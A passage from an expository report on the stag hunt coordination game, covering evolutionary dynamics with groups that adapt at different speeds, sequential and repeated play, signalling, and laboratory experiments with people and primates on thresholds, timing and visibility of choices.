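| 2 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.672 |
| 10 | 0.646 |

The faster group adapts to the slower group's behaviour before that behaviour has changed much. Near the threshold of 0.6, the slower group's distance from it counts √k times as much as the faster group's. With k = 4, a villager share one point above 0.6 can make up for a herder share almost two points below it.

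When the difference in speed is very large, the villagers' starting share almost entirely determines the outcome, unless the herders start extremely close to all-stag or all-hare. The all-stag basin then covers nearly 0.4 of all starting points, as it does in a single population, compared with 0.355 at equal speeds. All-hare has the larger basin in both cases.

### When slow adaptation is an advantage

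Villagers and herders both prefer all-stag, so neither group can gain at the other's expense by adapting slowly. In *The Red King Effect*, Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann (2003) studied games in which two species gain from cooperating but prefer different arrangements. They found that the species that evolves more slowly is likely to get the larger share of the benefits. The name reverses the Red Queen effect, the idea that species must evolve quickly to keep up with their rivals.

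In their game, each species can insist on its preferred arrangement or give way. If one insists and the other gives way, the one that insists gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they get nothing, and if both give way, each gets m, which is less than 2. Suppose m is 1.5 and half of each species insists at first. Insisting is the better choice only if less than a third of the other species insists, so both species begin to give way. The faster one gives way sooner, and once less than a third of it still insists, insisting becomes the better choice for the slower species.

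Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, note that Bergstrom and Lachmann's result reverses when m is below 1. If m is 0.5, insisting is the better choice as long as less than 60 percent of the other species insists. Starting from one half, both species then become more insistent, and the faster one passes 60 percent first, after which the other does better by giving way. Two poisonous butterfly species that benefit from sharing a warning pattern might be in this position, because if both give way, they swap patterns and still do not match. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, find that rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can also change which species benefits.

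These results concern a population's first approach to an equilibrium. Veller and colleagues also study finite populations in which rare mutations eventually move the species from one equilibrium to the other. When m is small, the species under weaker selection does better in the long run, and differences in generation time and mutation rate have no effect. This is because a species loses 1 by leaving the arrangement it dislikes and 2 − m by leaving the one it prefers. If m is below 1, the first loss is smaller, so chance changes happen more easily in the disliked arrangement, and a species under weak selection undergoes more of them.

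In the stag hunt, either group loses 3 if it alone leaves all-hare and 2 if it alone leaves all-stag. Whichever group is more prone to chance changes therefore leaves all-stag more easily than all-hare, and all-hare remains the favoured outcome in the long run. As in the Red King effect, the faster group adjusts to the slower one, which in the stag hunt can be good or bad for both. Slow villagers who mostly hunt stag can lead the herders to all-stag, and slow villagers who mostly hunt hare can lead them to all-hare. A companion chapter, also called *The Red King Effect*, compares slow evolution with having one's hands tied. A hunter can commit himself in a similar way by moving first.

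### When one hunter moves first

Suppose a leader chooses stag or hare, and a follower sees the choice before making his own. If the leader hunts stag, the follower gets 5 from stag and 3 from hare. If the leader hunts hare, the follower gets 0 from stag and 3 from hare. The follower therefore does best to match the leader. A leader who expects this hunts stag, because he gets 5 from stag and 3 from hare. This reasoning from the last move to the first is called backward induction. It gives all-stag in every stag hunt, whichever outcome is risk-dominant, because the leader in effect chooses between a and d.

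The argument extends to larger groups. *On Asynchronicity of Moves and Coordination* (Ambrus and Ishii, 2015) describes a model by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner in which firms decide one after another whether to adopt a better technical standard. Each firm sees the earlier decisions and knows that later firms will follow, so they all switch. Ten hunters who are all needed to catch a stag could all come to hunt it in the same way, although if they chose at the same time, each would need to be about 94 percent confident that any given other hunter would take part.

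All-hare is still a Nash equilibrium when one hunter moves first. If followers plan to hunt hare whatever the leader does, leaders do best to hunt hare too. Backward induction rules out this equilibrium because a follower who saw a leader hunting stag would lose 2 by sticking to his plan. But in a population that learns by copying, followers discover this only if some leaders try hunting stag.

A simple model shows how often they do. Let x be the share of leaders who hunt stag and y the share of followers who match their leader, while the other followers always hunt hare. Matching earns 2x more than always hunting hare, so

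dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5y − 3)

dy/dt = 2xy(1 − y).

The share of followers who match can only rise. If it reaches 0.6 before the last stag-hunting leaders disappear, the population goes to all-stag. From a starting y below 0.6, this happens if

x > 1 − e^(−[G(y) − G(0.6)]/2),

where G is the same function as before. If 45 percent of followers match at first, about 11 percent of leaders have to hunt stag. If 30 percent match, 38 percent of leaders do, but only 11 percent if followers learn four times as fast as leaders. About 74 percent of all starting points lead to all-stag, compared with 35.5 percent when the two groups choose at the same time.

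Random mistakes also favour stag here. Suppose there are 100 leaders and 100 followers, each player's payoff is an average over all partners, and everyone is hunting hare. If one leader hunts stag by mistake, every follower has a reason to answer stag with stag. If the followers make this change before the leader corrects the mistake, the other leaders have a reason to hunt stag too. Leaving all-stag takes mistakes by more than 40 followers. All-stag can therefore be the stochastically stable outcome when followers see leaders' choices, even though all-hare is risk-dominant in the game with simultaneous choices.

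### Contributions over several rounds

Players can also reveal their intentions gradually. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that two parties who distrust each other could divide a large contribution into small instalments, so that each can test the other's good faith while risking little. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013) studies when this works. In the model, each member of a group starts with some money and may contribute part of it in each round. If the group reaches a target by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose everything with probability p.

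In the simplest version, two players start with 1 each, the target is 1 and there is a single round. If both contribute a fair share of one half, each keeps 0.5. If a fair sharer's partner contributes nothing, the fair sharer keeps (1 − p)/2 on average and the partner keeps 1 − p. A player could also contribute the whole target alone, but would then have nothing left.

If p is below one half, contributing nothing is the best choice. Above one half, the choice between a fair share and nothing is a stag hunt, with a threshold share of fair sharers of

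(1 − p)/p.

This threshold equals the running example's 0.6 when p is 0.625, and it falls to one half when p is two thirds. A higher risk therefore makes cooperation easier to reach but lowers the payoff when cooperation fails. With only these two strategies and every starting share equally likely, the average final payoff is p − 1 + 1/(2p). It is 0.5 when p is one half or 1, but only 0.41 when p is about 0.71. Hilbe and colleagues also find the lowest payoffs at an intermediate risk in their simulations.

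With two rounds, players can contribute one half in either round and can make the later contribution depend on what their partner did in the earlier one. Hilbe and colleagues ran the replicator dynamics from 20,000 random starting populations with all eight possible strategies. They found three patterns:

- When p is below one half, players contribute in neither round.
- At intermediate risks, contributions rise sharply in both rounds, and those who contribute early make up most of the population. The second round makes the greatest difference to payoffs in this range.
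- At high risks, players increasingly wait. When failure is certain to cost them everything, contributions are twice as likely in the second round as in the first.

Early contributors succeed because of conditional cooperators, who wait and then contribute if their partner already has. Conditional cooperators do as well as non-contributors when their partner contributes nothing, and better when their partner contributes a fair share early. They can therefore survive among non-contributors and make it worthwhile for others to contribute early, much as followers who match the leader's move make it worthwhile for leaders to hunt stag.

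Early contributions help a population start cooperating, but they may become less common afterwards. Once most players cooperate, early contributions are less necessary and waiting is safer. Because contributions per round are limited, a player who has contributed nothing by the halfway point can no longer be made to contribute more than a fair share.

Hilbe and colleagues also simulated larger groups whose members respond to the total contributed so far. At some levels of risk, pairs almost always reach the target while groups of twelve usually fail. More rounds reduce this difference, especially at intermediate risks, but do not remove it. Even with twelve rounds and a risk close to 1, some groups miss the target. In the model, late contributions are worth as much as early ones, so it probably overstates the benefit of extra rounds where delay is harmful.

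### Forward-looking players who revise in turn

Hunters who keep hunting together indefinitely may change their methods at different times, so whoever changes knows what his partner is committed to for the moment. In *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, Lagunoff and Matsui (1996) study two players who take turns revising their choices and care about future payoffs. They prove that sufficiently patient players always reach the best outcome if both receive the same payoff in every case. Hunters who share their whole catch equally would meet this condition, since each would get 5 from hunting stag together, 3 from hunting hare together and 1.5 from a mismatch.

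The proof begins with two hunters who are already hunting stag. Leaving would immediately lower a hunter's payoff, so he would do it only if he expected his partner to punish him for staying. But the punishment would hurt the partner just as much, so the partner would carry it out only under threat of an even worse punishment. These losses cannot keep growing, because payoffs have a lower limit, so neither hunter stops hunting stag. A patient hare hunter knows this and is willing to switch to stag and accept a payoff of 1.5 for a while, because his partner will follow him.

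In an ordinary stag hunt, a hunter who deserts gets a hare while his partner gets nothing, so the proof fails. If players are very patient and can respond to the whole history of the game, many outcomes are possible, including inefficient ones. If they are very impatient, they stay in whichever equilibrium they start in.

Ambrus and Ishii derive exact conditions for players who revise at random times and respond only to their partner's current choice. Let θ be the discount rate multiplied by the average time between a player's chances to revise. This measure of friction is small if players are patient or can revise often. In the running example, all-stag is the only possible long-run outcome if the following two conditions hold.

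A hare hunter must be willing to switch to stag alone. He gets nothing until his partner next has a chance to revise, and 5 after that. His average payoff is 5/(1 + θ), which exceeds 3 if θ is below two thirds.

A stag hunter must also be willing to stay even if he expects his partner to leave at the next chance. By staying, he gains 2 until the partner leaves, then loses 3 until his own next chance. The two periods are equally long on average, but the loss comes later and is discounted, so he stays if 2 exceeds 3/(1 + θ), which requires θ to be above one half. Without discounting, he would compare 2 with 3, the same two losses that determine risk dominance.

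All-stag is therefore the only outcome when θ is between one half and two thirds. Outside this range, the pair can end in either equilibrium, and no level of friction makes all-hare the only outcome. If a hare is worth 2, all-stag is the only outcome whenever θ is below 1.5, however patient the players are. If a hare is worth more than about 3.09, no level of friction rules out all-hare. The hare's value in the running example is just below this threshold.

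For larger groups of patient players with identical strategies, Ambrus and Ishii find that all-stag is the only outcome if stag is the better choice on average when every number of other stag hunters is equally likely. If ten hunters all have to take part to get 5 each, hunting stag yields 0.5 on average, so a hare must be worth less than that.

### Revising in a large population

A hunter who switches to stag can expect to influence a single partner, but in a large population he has to predict what everyone else will do. Akihiko Matsui and Kiminori Matsuyama introduced a model of this situation in 1995. In it, players commit to a strategy for a random length of time and choose the best one given a correct forecast of what the population will do. *Monotone methods for equilibrium selection under perfect foresight dynamics* (Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer, 2008) extends the model to more complex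 games.

Suppose everyone hunts stag, but players expect all who revise from now on to switch to hare. Over the period of a new commitment, the average share of stag hunters, with later times discounted, is

(1 + θ)/(2 + θ).

Stag is then worth less than 3 if θ is below one half, so the expectation is self-fulfilling. If everyone hunts hare and players expect a general switch to stag, the average share of stag hunters is 1/(2 + θ), which is at most one half. Stag is then worth at most 2.5, so nobody starts the switch. Low friction therefore favours the risk-dominant outcome.

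| Friction (θ) in the running example | Two players | Large population |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Either outcome can last | Expectations can end all-stag but not all-hare |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | Only all-stag lasts | Both outcomes resist changes in expectations |
| Above 2/3 | Either outcome can last | Both outcomes resist changes in expectations |

If a hare is worth 2, the large population's result reverses, and expectations can move the population out of all-hare when θ is below one half. *Fast Equilibrium Selection* adds random payoff changes to a similar model. Even if these changes are very small, completely patient players choose the risk-dominant outcome. If players are impatient, history can matter again, because for some payoffs they have to do what enough of the population is already doing.

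### Preparing before a deadline

A deadline can remove the difficulty of coordinating on the better outcome when there are two players. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2013) study players who prepare a choice and can revise it at random moments until a deadline, when their final choices take effect. If the players have enough time and one outcome is best for both, as in every stag hunt, that outcome is the only equilibrium outcome.

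Once both hunters have prepared for stag, neither has a reason to change. A hunter who prepares for stag alone can therefore expect his partner to follow at the next opportunity, and he risks getting nothing only if neither of them has another chance to revise. In the running example, suppose both have prepared for hare and have equally frequent chances. Close to the deadline, if T is the remaining time measured in average intervals between one player's chances, switching to stag is worth

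4(1 − e^(−2T)).

The 4 is the average of the 5 he gets if his partner revises first and follows, and the 3 he gets if he revises first and goes back to hare. Switching becomes worthwhile once T exceeds about 0.69. A hunter loses nothing by preparing in this model, whereas in the repeated game he goes without food while he waits for his partner.

### Signals before the hunt

Talking before a hunt takes even less effort than preparing for it, and a hunter can say one thing and do another. In *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information*, Skyrms (2002) nevertheless finds that signals with no direct effect on payoffs greatly change how the stag hunt evolves, including the stability of its equilibria and the size of their basins of attraction.

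Suppose everyone hunts hare and nobody ever raises a hand before hunting. A few newcomers raise a hand, hunt stag with anyone who does the same, and hunt hare with everyone else. They earn 3 from the existing population and 5 from each other, so they spread. Arthur Robson described this kind of invasion in 1990, and game theorists call it the secret handshake. Once the newcomers have taken over, everyone raises a hand and the signal no longer distinguishes anyone, but it did so for long enough to move the population from hare to stag.

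If some hare hunters already raise a hand, the threshold of 0.6 applies only among those who use the signal. For example, if hand-raising hare hunters make up 1 percent of the population, newcomers spread once they exceed 1.5 percent. The signal helps newcomers less when more hare hunters already use it.

Signals can also create stable mixtures. Suppose half the population raises a hand and half does not, and everyone hunts stag with people who send the other signal and hare with people who send the same one. Each player earns 5 half the time and 3 otherwise, for an average of 4. If one kind becomes rarer, it meets the other kind more often and earns more, so the population returns to an even split. The signals continue to carry information, but half of all pairs hunt hare. These examples assume that people meet at random, and Zollman, in *Talking to Neighbors*, finds very different results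 when the population is spatially structured.

Aumann's objection that hare hunters would also promise to hunt stag does not apply to the running example, but it does if c rises from 3 to 4, because a hare hunter can then gain by raising a hand and deceiving newcomers. Newcomers then have to make up three quarters of those who use the signal to do better than the deceivers. An unused signal can still start the move to all-stag, because there are no deceivers at first, and one who appears later earns only 4 from a newcomer, while newcomers earn 5 from each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, the deceiver would earn more than the newcomers and the handshake would fail.

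The order of talking and deciding may matter for players who reason about each other's motives. Charness describes Farrell's view that Aumann's objection is compelling if a hunter decides what to do before he chooses his message, but less clearly so if he chooses the message first. Charness also cites a model by Sjaak Hurkens in which sending messages can be costly, and infers that even a slight dislike of lying would let one-way messages lead to the payoff-dominant outcome. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* reports experimental support for Aumann's view that agreements made through messages are fragile.

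## What experiments show about thresholds and timing

In laboratory stag hunts, fewer people hunt stag when the threshold is high, but groups with the same payoffs can still end at opposite extremes. Both patterns appear in data that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled from eight earlier experiments, in which 970 people in 90 sessions played with changing partners and could not talk beforehand.

In some of these games, a hare was worth the same whatever the partner did, as in the running example. The table rescales their payoffs so that a shared stag is worth 5 and a lone stag hunter gets 0.

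| Value of a hare | Threshold | Subjects | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 | Range across sessions in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 0.33 | 10 | 90% | 100% | one session |
| 2.50 | 0.50 | 90 | 69% | 90% | 70–100% |
| 3.44 | 0.69 | 90 | 73% | 53% | 36–69% |
| 3.75 | 0.75 | 110 | 60% | 56% | 0–100% |
| 4.00 | 0.80 | 80 | 41% | 13% | 0–50% |

The running example, with a hare worth 3, falls between the second and third rows. The threshold matters more in round 8 than in round 1, so people seem to learn its effect by playing.

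At a threshold of 0.75, by round 8 everybody hunted stag in some sessions and nobody did in others. One would expect this of a game with two stable outcomes, but the sessions come from three experiments with different procedures, so the sessions' different starting points may not be the only cause. Among games with a threshold of 0.8, for example, Dal Bó and colleagues found more stag hunting in experiments where the same two people were likely to meet more often.

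### Sixteen games at once

Most earlier experiments used thresholds between two thirds and 0.8. To cover a wider range, Dal Bó and colleagues had 70 students at Brown University play sixteen stag hunts side by side on one screen, for fifteen rounds, with a new partner in each round. Two stag hunters got 90 points each, and two hare hunters got 60 each. When one player hunted stag and the other hare, the payoffs varied from game to game. Each student earned $35 per 100 points for one randomly chosen game, plus $10 for taking part.

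Each cell below gives the threshold, followed by the share of students who chose stag in the first and last rounds, all in percent.

| Hare hunter's payoff against stag (c) | Lone stag hunter gets 40 | Gets 30 | Gets 20 | Gets 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 80: 60 → 50 | 86: 51 → 21 | 89: 39 → 11 | 91: 40 → 9 |
| 65 | 44: 73 → 84 | 55: 56 → 36 | 62: 47 → 20 | 67: 44 → 10 |
| 45 | 31: 84 → 96 | 40: 74 → 80 | 47: 59 → 40 | 53: 43 → 19 |
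| 25 | 24: 84 → 97 | 32: 81 → 96 | 38: 73 → 91 | 43: 63 → 57 |

In thirteen of the sixteen games, the share of stag hunters moved away from the threshold, as the models of copying predict. In the other three, the share started above the threshold and fell anyway.

Averaging across the students' four separate sessions may account for part of this. In the game with a threshold of 43 percent, stag hunting rose above 90 percent in one session and fell below 20 percent in another. Each student also saw only their own partner's choice each round, so a few bad matches could make stag look worse than it was.

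The threshold does not fully predict the final shares either. Half the students chose stag in the last round of a game with a threshold of 80 percent, but only 40 percent did in a game with a threshold of 47 percent. A lone stag hunter got 40 points in the first game and 20 in the second. Students may have given the worst outcome more weight than it has in the formula for the threshold.

### Stag hunting when hare is risk-dominant

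One of the sixteen games, with payoffs a = 90, b = 20, c = 65 and d = 60, is close to the running example. Its threshold is 0.62, so all-hare is risk-dominant. On the crowded screen, stag hunting in this game fell from 47 to 20 percent. Dal Bó and colleagues then had 68 other students play only this game for fifteen rounds. A larger share chose stag from the start, and that share rose to a high level.

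This is consistent with the theory that rare mistakes favour all-hare, since that theory concerns a far longer period than fifteen rounds. But it shows that risk dominance poorly predicts what a new group will do. The starting share of stag players matters more, and here it depended on something other than the game's payoffs.

Dal Bó and colleagues tested two explanations for the difference. The first was that sixteen games were too much to think about, in which case a single game with more options might also reduce stag hunting. But when they added three choices between hare and stag, students behaved much as they had with two. The second was that people carry over expectations from one game to another. On the screen with sixteen games, students were more likely to choose stag in the first round if the neighbouring games had lower thresholds. The estimated effect was no longer statistically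 significant by the last round.

Variety can also favour stag. Frederick Rankin, John Van Huyck and Raymond Battalio reported in 2000 that when people played a series of similar stag hunts with changing payoffs, any convention that emerged was to hunt stag. Perhaps people who have no identical past game to guide them look for a principle that fits every game, and "choose the best outcome for both" is an easy one to find.

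Attitudes to risk seem to explain little of this behaviour. In another version of the sixteen-game experiment, 70 students earned points that each added one percentage point to their chance of winning $35. Because the only outcomes were $35 or nothing, even a player who dislikes risk should want as many points as possible on average. If risk aversion had been discouraging players from choosing stag, more of them should have chosen it in this version. The results of the two versions differed significantly in three of the sixteen games in the first round and in none by the last.

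This test therefore does not support the models of risk-seeking and risk-averse populations, although it depends on people treating chances of a prize as the theory assumes. It also does not settle whether more cautious individuals behave differently from others, but a later experiment with groups of four found that they do.

### How much a better choice gains

Doubling every payoff difference doubles the speed of the replicator dynamics without moving the threshold. Battalio, Larry Samuelson and Van Huyck tested this in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (2001). Their 192 subjects played in groups of eight for 75 rounds. Their three games all have a threshold of 0.8, so stag is the better choice only if at least six of the other seven players hunt it. The games differ in how much a player gains from the better choice.

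| Payoffs a, b, c, d | Stag's average advantage | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 0, 35, 40 | 50x − 40 | 53% | 31% |
| 45, 0, 40, 20 | 25x − 20 | 70% | 55% |
| 45, 0, 42, 12 | 15x − 12 | 75% | 71% |

The percentages come from the pooled data of Dal Bó and colleagues. The last row also includes 64 people who played an equivalent game in a later experiment. All three shares start below the threshold and fall, and the decline is fastest where the incentive is largest, as the replicator equation predicts.

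Battalio and colleagues also found that groups with a larger incentive were more likely to end at all-hare. The equation doesn't predict this for groups that start with the same share of stag hunters, but these groups started with different shares. In the game with the largest incentive, only 53 percent chose stag in the first round.

One reason may be that hare is also safer in that game. It pays 35 or 40, so the partner's choice hardly matters, whereas in the game with the smallest incentive it pays 42 or 12. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* varies the incentive and hare's relative safety separately. A larger incentive made people respond more strongly to past play, but they chose stag as often as before when the relative spread of the two strategies' payoffs stayed the same. Hare hunting increased sharply when hare became relatively safer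 and the incentive stayed the same. Together, the two experiments support the claim that incentives affect speed, and suggest that hare's safety caused much of the difference in outcomes.

### When everyone is needed

Requiring more people to cooperate should make a good outcome much harder to reach. The standard test is the weak-link game, in which each member of a group chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and the group's result depends on the lowest effort. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran it with groups of 14 to 16 people. Each one-point increase in the lowest effort added 20 cents to everyone's payoff, and each point of a player's own effort cost that player 10 cents.

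All players do best when everyone chooses an effort of 7, but the lowest effort in these groups soon fell to 1. When the same two people played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs reached the best outcome.

An extra step of effort is worthwhile if there is at least an even chance that everyone else will match it. With one partner, a player needs to be at least 50 percent confident that the partner will match it. With fourteen others who decide independently, each has to be about 95 percent likely to do so. Pairs also have an advantage because a player who raises his effort can show his partner that matching it is worthwhile. In a group of fifteen, one person's extra effort doesn't change the lowest effort, so nobody gains from it.

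The pattern of contacts can matter too, even when people interact only with neighbours. In Ellison's model, hare hunting spreads easily around a circle if it is risk-dominant. In *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, people arranged around a circle coordinated on the payoff-dominant outcome less often than people in separate, closed groups. The number of neighbours each person had on the circle made no difference in the long run. A closed group can keep hunting stag whatever people outside it do, but every player on a circle has neighbours who also respond to people further away.

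### Many short rounds or a few long ones

A player who expects many more rounds has more reason to accept an early loss in the hope that others will follow. Berninghaus and Ehrhart (1998), in *Time horizon and equilibrium selection in tacit coordination games*, tested this with groups of eight playing a weak-link game. They divided the same total stake among 10, 30 or 90 rounds. The best outcome emerged in one of six groups with 10 rounds, three of six with 30 and five of six with 90.

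The samples are small, and if the number of rounds made no difference, a split between the shortest and longest conditions at least this uneven would still arise about 8 percent of the time. More rounds also meant less money at stake in each, and people might experiment more freely when a mistake costs little.

In *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023) varied the number of rounds and the stakes separately. Their 312 participants in Copenhagen formed 78 groups of four, which played 10 or 50 rounds at low or high stakes. At low stakes, everyone got 0.90 Danish kroner per round if all chose 7. A player who chose 1 was sure of 0.60, and a player who chose 7 got nothing if someone else chose 1. Rescaled to a best payoff of 5, these amounts are 5, 3.33 and 0, close to the running example. But a player choosing between 1 and 7 had to rely on three other people,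 and 7 had the higher expected payoff only if each of them was more than about 87 percent likely to choose it.

| Condition | Groups reaching the best outcome |
|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 3 of 38 |
| 50 rounds | 4 of 40 |
| Low stakes | 4 of 36 |
| High stakes | 3 of 42 |

Neither the number of rounds nor the stakes made a noticeable difference. In the 50-round games, people changed their effort more often when the stakes were low (29 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent), but coordination was no better. Only two of the 40 groups moved from a lower starting point to the best outcome.

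The two experiments differ mainly in what happened after the first round. In Berninghaus and Ehrhart's experiment, players who had chosen the lowest effort in their group raised it in the next round in 48 to 68 percent of cases, compared with only 8 to 24 percent in Copenhagen. Several details of the designs might explain this difference. Berninghaus and Ehrhart let players revise their choice before a time limit, and repeated the previous choice if a player did nothing. Players who had chosen a high effort would then keep it unless they actively lowered it, which would give others time to raise theirs. The Copenhagen players had to make a new choice every round. Extra effort also brought them a smaller benefit relative to its cost, a change meant to offset the high efforts that Danish players had made in an earlier study.

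The Copenhagen experiment is better evidence on the effect of extra rounds alone, because it was much larger and its smaller groups should have made coordination easier. Extra rounds could still help when people's choices carry over unless they change them.

Gärtner and colleagues also measured personal traits. Risk-averse players chose lower effort in the first round and were less likely to exceed the group's previous minimum in later rounds. Groups with higher scores on a short test of reflective thinking ended with a higher minimum effort. These are correlations, but the result for risk aversion suggests that caution can matter when one person's low effort is enough to waste another's high effort.

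### Revising in continuous time

Models in which players revise at different moments often favour the better outcome. In 2018, Ailin Leng and colleagues tested whether weak-link groups coordinate better when players can revise almost continuously. Players could change their effort every 0.3 seconds for a minute, earning money throughout, and each group repeated this ten times. According to Gärtner and colleagues, these groups coordinated no better than groups that played in ordinary rounds.

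In this experiment, a player who tested a higher effort for 0.3 seconds risked only half a percent of the minute's earnings. But players made most of their large changes at the beginning of each minute and then stayed put, so the game may have worked more like ten rounds than like continuous play. The Copenhagen groups also raised their efforts at each fresh start and then let them fall again. People seem to try for the better outcome when they start anew, and extra chances to revise between starts add little.

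The result also has limited bearing on the two-hunter models, in which one player's move is enough to make the other follow. In a weak-link group, a player who raises his effort gains nothing until everyone else at the minimum does the same. Experiments with pairs would test those models more closely.

### Seeing the partner's choice first

In theory, two hunters reach all-stag if one sees the other's choice before choosing. Sarah Brosnan and her collaborators have studied pairs of monkeys, apes and people with choices either visible or hidden. Two animals that both chose stag got 4 units of food each, a lone stag hunter got nothing, and a hare hunter always got 1. The threshold is only 0.25, so stag is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant as this report uses the term, although Brosnan's group calls hare risk-dominant because it guarantees a payoff.

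Brosnan, Parrish and colleagues (2011), in *Comparative Economics*, had players hand one of two tokens to an experimenter. They did not explain the payoffs to any of the players, including the 26 pairs of students, who played 40 rounds for 25 cents or a dollar per round. Only five student pairs hunted stag together in at least three quarters of the rounds. Ten settled on hare, and eight never hunted stag together.

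This poor result in an easy stag hunt points to an assumption in the models of copying that at least one pair has already succeeded at hunting stag together. Until that happens, players have no success to copy. Someone who tries stag alone gets nothing and learns only that it failed.

One of six pairs of capuchin monkeys chose stag together more often than chance. Six of ten chimpanzee pairs at a research centre in Texas learned to match each other's choices, but they matched on hare as often as on stag. Two of four pairs at another centre, whose chimpanzees had much more experience with cognitive tests, settled on stag. The experimenters then put up a barrier so that the partners in these two pairs could not see each other's tokens. One pair still chose stag together 99 percent of the time, while the other lost its preference for stag.

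In *Old World Monkeys are More Similar to Humans Than New World Monkeys* (2012), Brosnan, Wilson and Beran tested the game more systematically on a computer. The screen showed each choice either as soon as a player made it or only after both had chosen.

| Players | Choices visible at once | Choices hidden until both had chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Capuchin monkeys | All four pairs learned to hunt stag | None did at first; after more practice, one of five pairs kept it up |
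| Rhesus monkeys, by first condition | All three pairs learned to hunt stag | Both pairs learned to hunt stag |
| Students in separate booths | 10 of 30 pairs mostly stag, 4 mostly hare | 4 of 29 pairs mostly stag, 10 mostly hare |

The capuchins' results are consistent with one monkey simply copying the other. If the second monkey picks the same picture as the first, the first gets 4 units for stag and 1 for hare, and soon learns to choose stag. Neither needs to predict what the other will do. This method no longer worked when the choices were hidden, even for pairs that had been hunting stag together in most rounds.

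The rhesus monkeys needed no such cue, but only two pairs started with hidden choices. When two other pairs switched from visible to hidden choices, one kept hunting stag and the other gradually stopped.

Among the students, joint stag hunting was more common when choices were visible, as the theory of sequential play predicts. The increase fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and two thirds of the pairs still did not hunt stag consistently. The experiment did not assign a leader and a follower, so both players could choose before seeing what the other did. Some games with visible choices were therefore simultaneous in practice.

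Talking was more strongly associated with success. Other students sat side by side with their choices hidden and were free to speak. All 22 pairs that discussed the game settled on stag, while the five that talked only about other things settled on hare. Brosnan and colleagues suggest that talking about the next move may give the same kind of information as seeing it. But the pairs chose what to talk about. Those that never found the larger reward may have thought there was nothing to discuss, so their silence about the game could be a result of settling on hare as well as a cause.

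Chimpanzees sometimes create an order of moves without an experimenter arranging it. *Some dogs can find the payoff-dominant outcome in the Assurance game* describes experiments in which one chimpanzee consistently set off towards the stag option and the other followed. The follower could see the leader committing to that option.

### Delays that differ between strategies

None of the experiments described here pays players later for one choice than for the other, so they do not test the models in which a longer delay for stag moves the threshold. An experimenter could pay for hares at once and for stags a week later, but that would mainly test impatience. If players valued a delayed shared stag at 4.5 instead of 5, the running example's threshold would rise from 0.6 to 0.67 without the population growth that moves it in the biological models.

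An experiment could avoid this problem by delaying only the news about stag hunts and paying participants for both choices at the same time. This would also test the imitation model's prediction that the threshold stays at 0.6.
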